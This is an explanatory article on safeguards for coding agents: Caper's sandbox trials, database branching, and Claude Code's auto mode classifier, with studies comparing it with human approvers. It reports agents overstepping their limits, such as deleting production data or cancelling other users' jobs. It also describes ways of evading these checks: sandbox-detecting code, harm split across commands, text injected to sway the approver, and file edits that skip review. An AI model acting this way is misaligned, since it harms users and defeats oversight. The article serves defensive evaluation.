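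The results show a trade-off between fast branching and fast queries. Neon gives each branch its own computing power, so queries stay fast, but it was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Part of this gap is network delay, because Ang and colleagues used Neon as a cloud service and ran Dolt on their own server. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. In a 1,000-step search, Neon finished 33 steps before the time limit and Dolt finished 170. Neon's service allowed only 20 active branches at once, which stopped it early.

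Checking one migration before it goes live needs only a single branch for a few minutes, which is much less demanding than BranchBench's workloads. The benchmark's results are therefore little reason to avoid testing a migration in a branch before approving it. They matter more for a company that wants every agent to test every database change in a fresh branch.

Branching only the database can also mislead the agent. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries out different table structures from a Python session. If only the database is restored to an earlier state, the Python session still holds the structure from the abandoned attempt. If only the session is restored, database changes carry over into the next attempt. The paper's prototype, Chkpt, can save the files and running programs alongside the database branch. In early tests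 it saved 1 GB of files and memory in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for existing container tools.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores only the state that the system saved. Once data has left the sandbox, its recipient can keep it. Caper therefore blocks the network during the trial and reports each attempted connection. Downloads from approved sources are less risky, because a rollback removes whatever they put in the container. (The request itself still has to be harmless.)

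This protects outside systems, but it also prevents Caper from showing what a request to such a system would do. Its sandbox would have stopped the web request that deleted PocketOS's database, but the report would have listed only an attempt to contact Railway, not the loss of a database. If a team opens the network for such requests, the approver has to judge them by their text again. Caper's developers suggest a proxy that records requests and returns made-up answers, but the answers would not reveal the real consequences either.

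For some cloud changes, a system can issue a second command that reverses the first. In Yan's example, an agent starts a cloud server and then fails a later check, so the rollback would have to shut down the server as well as restore the local files. Someone has to define a reverse for every permitted operation, and some operations have none. A deleted storage volume can be restored only if the provider keeps a copy. Dong and colleagues write that reversing changes to a remote database needs cooperation from that service, such as through its own transactions. The program can also delay an action, such as sending an email, until an approver has accepted everything else.

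A trial shows what happened in one run. When Caper allows a command, it keeps the result of that run instead of running the command again, so the command can't behave differently before its changes take effect. But the same program may do something else in a later run, depending on the time, chance or the machine. This matters whenever a team tests code in one place and runs it in another, as with a Neon branch or a build script that later runs on a company server.

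Caper also covers only shell commands. Agents often change files through a separate editing tool, and the harness has to check those edits. If an edit adds harmful code, Caper may catch the harm when a later command runs that code, but it does not check edits that do damage themselves, such as overwriting a settings file.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. Such an attacker could write code that detects a sandbox and waits, or spread the damage over several commands that each look acceptable. They could also try to influence the approver through text that ends up in the effects report. The approver has instructions to treat that text as evidence and not to obey it, but nobody has tested how well this works against a determined attacker. The 6.7% and 7.8% harm rates therefore apply only to mistakes and to attacks prepared without Caper in mind.

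## A trial with people and records from deployed tools: who should approve

In Caper, a model decides whether a command's effects are acceptable. In coding agents, users long made this decision themselves. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model makes most of these decisions. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic supports the change with a trial that compared the model with people and with records from real sessions. Outside researchers have since tested auto mode on harder requests.

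### How people answer permission prompts

A permission prompt shows the agent's proposed action and asks the user to allow or reject it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts, and its August figure was 97%. Users were much stricter with plans, in which Claude describes its approach before starting work, and rejected 39% of them.

Many people had largely stopped answering prompts. In June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node script, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent to allowing any command.

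Anthropic interprets these figures as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many prompts stop reading them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. If 2 in 1,000 commands are harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.8% of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

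The prompts themselves make careful review difficult. Most prompts in deployed tools show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which is less informative than a plan or a list of changed lines. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do, with some reports in both groups. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012, before LLM agents, in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app.

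### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode on the same commands.

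The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had also reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, misses would have fallen only from 116 to 110.

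The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only some of the misses, since the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The trial may understate how well developers protect their own systems. The testers had none of their own work at stake, did not know the project, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, although they did not know that the evaluation concerned their answers to prompts.

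The choice of commands probably helped auto mode. A model that compares each action with the user's request can easily recognise a clearly dangerous command in the middle of an ordinary task, much more easily than typical overeager behaviour. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for either side in the trial, so the block rates are hard to judge. The vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. These objections are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points on such commands, but they are a reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed property of human review.

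A smaller trial produced a much higher figure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep people alert. Some of the overreach was fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants allowed.

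For another group in Yan's trial, a model reviewed each action first and referred doubtful ones to the participant. The model referred all seven overreach actions, and participants approved 46% of them. Detecting a problem helps much less if the decision then goes to someone who tends to approve.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode usually blocks a suspicious action itself instead of asking the user. A proposed action goes through these steps:

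1. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules that the user and the company have written. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would permit almost any code, such as a rule for all Python scripts.
2. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project directory, run without further checks.
3. Everything else, including the remaining shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions about what to block. On the first pass it answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
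4. If the first pass flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier's default instructions contain more than twenty blocking rules, which Anthropic divides into hard and soft ones. A hard rule applies even if the user asks for the action, while a soft rule does not apply if the user's message names the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history on a server, but "clean up the repo" does not.

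In Anthropic's March description, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to get an action approved, and malicious text on a web page cannot reach the classifier. A separate program scans tool output for such text and warns the agent. When Anthropic included the explanations and output, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. But without them, if the agent proposes to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is. Anthropic has since added some context, such as the state of the Git repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

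### Misses and false blocks in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published these results for the classifier in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first pass had flagged. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

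In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried different instructions to correct this but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 2 are harmful. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the classifier blocks about 4 of the 998 harmless actions. At a miss rate of 17%, it blocks 1.66 harmful actions on average and lets through 0.34, or about one harmful action in every three batches of this size. Roughly seven in ten of its blocks are therefore mistakes. Most of these mistakes do little harm, because the agent tries another way.

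Later work made the classifier harder to attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic mainly responded by giving the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to real traffic, and the figure doesn't replace the 17%, which measures well-meant overreach rather than deliberate attacks.

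Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode and other safeguards turned off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *AJAR* that if an agent ignores a planted instruction, a test does not reveal whether the check would have allowed the attack. Their method therefore presents a check with actions that the task does not need, whether or not an agent proposed them, and counts how many the check allows. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constant prompting but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results.

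### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

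These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose that 10,000 sessions in each mode include 5 with serious harm, and that the systems flag all of these. If they flag 80 manual sessions in total but 208 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although auto mode has prevented no serious harm. This could happen if, for instance, a blocked attempt were enough to flag a session. Anthropic does not report the number of flagged sessions or the rate of harm across all sessions.

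Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The opposite bias is also possible, because people leave auto mode running on longer tasks, which gives the agent more opportunities to do damage. The comparison is consistent with the trial but adds little support for its results.

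### A test with ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), found a miss rate of 81.0%. The study has the same lead author as *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine operations. The operations were cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services, and deleting stored files or Git branches. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many objects they could cover, and whether those objects were in a test or a production system.

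An answer key listed the objects the agent was allowed to change in each task. Each task also had similar objects nearby that the agent had to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers with auto mode on. Another model compared each change with the key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

| Actions counted | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
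|---|---|---|
| All 253 that changed something | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from file edits. The classifier never reviewed 51 of the harmful actions because they were edits inside the project directory. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in project files, and when the agent could not find the expected command, it edited those files instead. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review them through version control. This reason makes sense for source code but is less convincing for files that control running systems.

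Most of the remaining difference comes from which requests were tested. Somebody had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as going too far. Ji and colleagues chose requests with unclear limits, and attribute the gap to the different workload rather than to an error in Anthropic's figure. Auto mode's results varied just as widely in *Shall We Approve?*, from 14.8% harm on SABER to 62.7% on YoloFS-Ext, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier.

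A follow-up suggests that much of the 81.0% reflects missing information rather than poor judgment. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. The checks missed 13 of 24 harmful actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 harmful actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, while the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

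Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the limits to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and, in most tasks, software component. They gave the checks the same recorded actions again, once with the original request and once with the longer one:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
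| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits in the request helped the agents as well as the checks. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs included a proposal to change a forbidden object. Using a stronger model as the classifier did not bring a similar improvement. Misses rose slightly in Codex and Qwen Code, and fell in Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer, which counts as a block. The stated limits came from the answer key and were therefore complete, so a real user's instructions would probably help less.

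The tests also show that a classifier can miss more harmful actions when it cannot read tool output. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions under a common procedure. With the limits stated, the models missed 60% of the harmful job cancellations when they could not read earlier tool output and 4% when they could, because that output often contains the only record of who owns a job.

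### Which decisions to leave to a person

The user who made the request knows which files or jobs they meant, information that a classifier often lacks. This gives a human approver an advantage, provided that the approval prompt identifies the target and the person reads it.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. Anthropic's own testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, but a developer who expects one production change, knows the system and can see the exact target is in a much better position than a tester facing a fiftieth prompt in an unfamiliar project. Nobody has measured how much better such a developer does.

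Careful review is possible only if prompts are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tired reviewer about everything can be less safe than asking less often. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial is consistent with this, so the 84% cut in prompts from sandboxing should help. But the testers missed most dangerous commands from the start, so the prompt also has to show the effects of the action, as Caper's report does for local files.

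A team can reserve chosen operations for a person and leave the rest to auto mode. In Claude Code, these settings require approval before Terraform, a common tool for managing cloud infrastructure, applies a change:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(terraform apply:*)"]
  },
  "autoMode": {
    "hard_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Never delete a production database or its backups"
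    ]
  }
}
```

The `ask` rule produces a prompt even if the classifier would have allowed the command. The second rule is a hard rule written in plain English, and `$defaults` keeps the built-in rules. Neither is as certain as withholding the permission altogether. The `ask` rule covers only commands that begin as written, so Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the full command where a firmer checkpoint is needed. The hard rule depends on the model's judgment.

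The customers in Vorwerck's article, whom Anthropic selected, divide the work similarly. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Nuro also runs agents overnight, when an `ask` rule could hold up the work until morning because nobody is available to answer the prompt. Without a user interface, Claude Code ends the run after repeated blocks because there is no user to ask. For unattended work, a team should therefore deny production changes outright or, better, give the agent no credentials that permit them.
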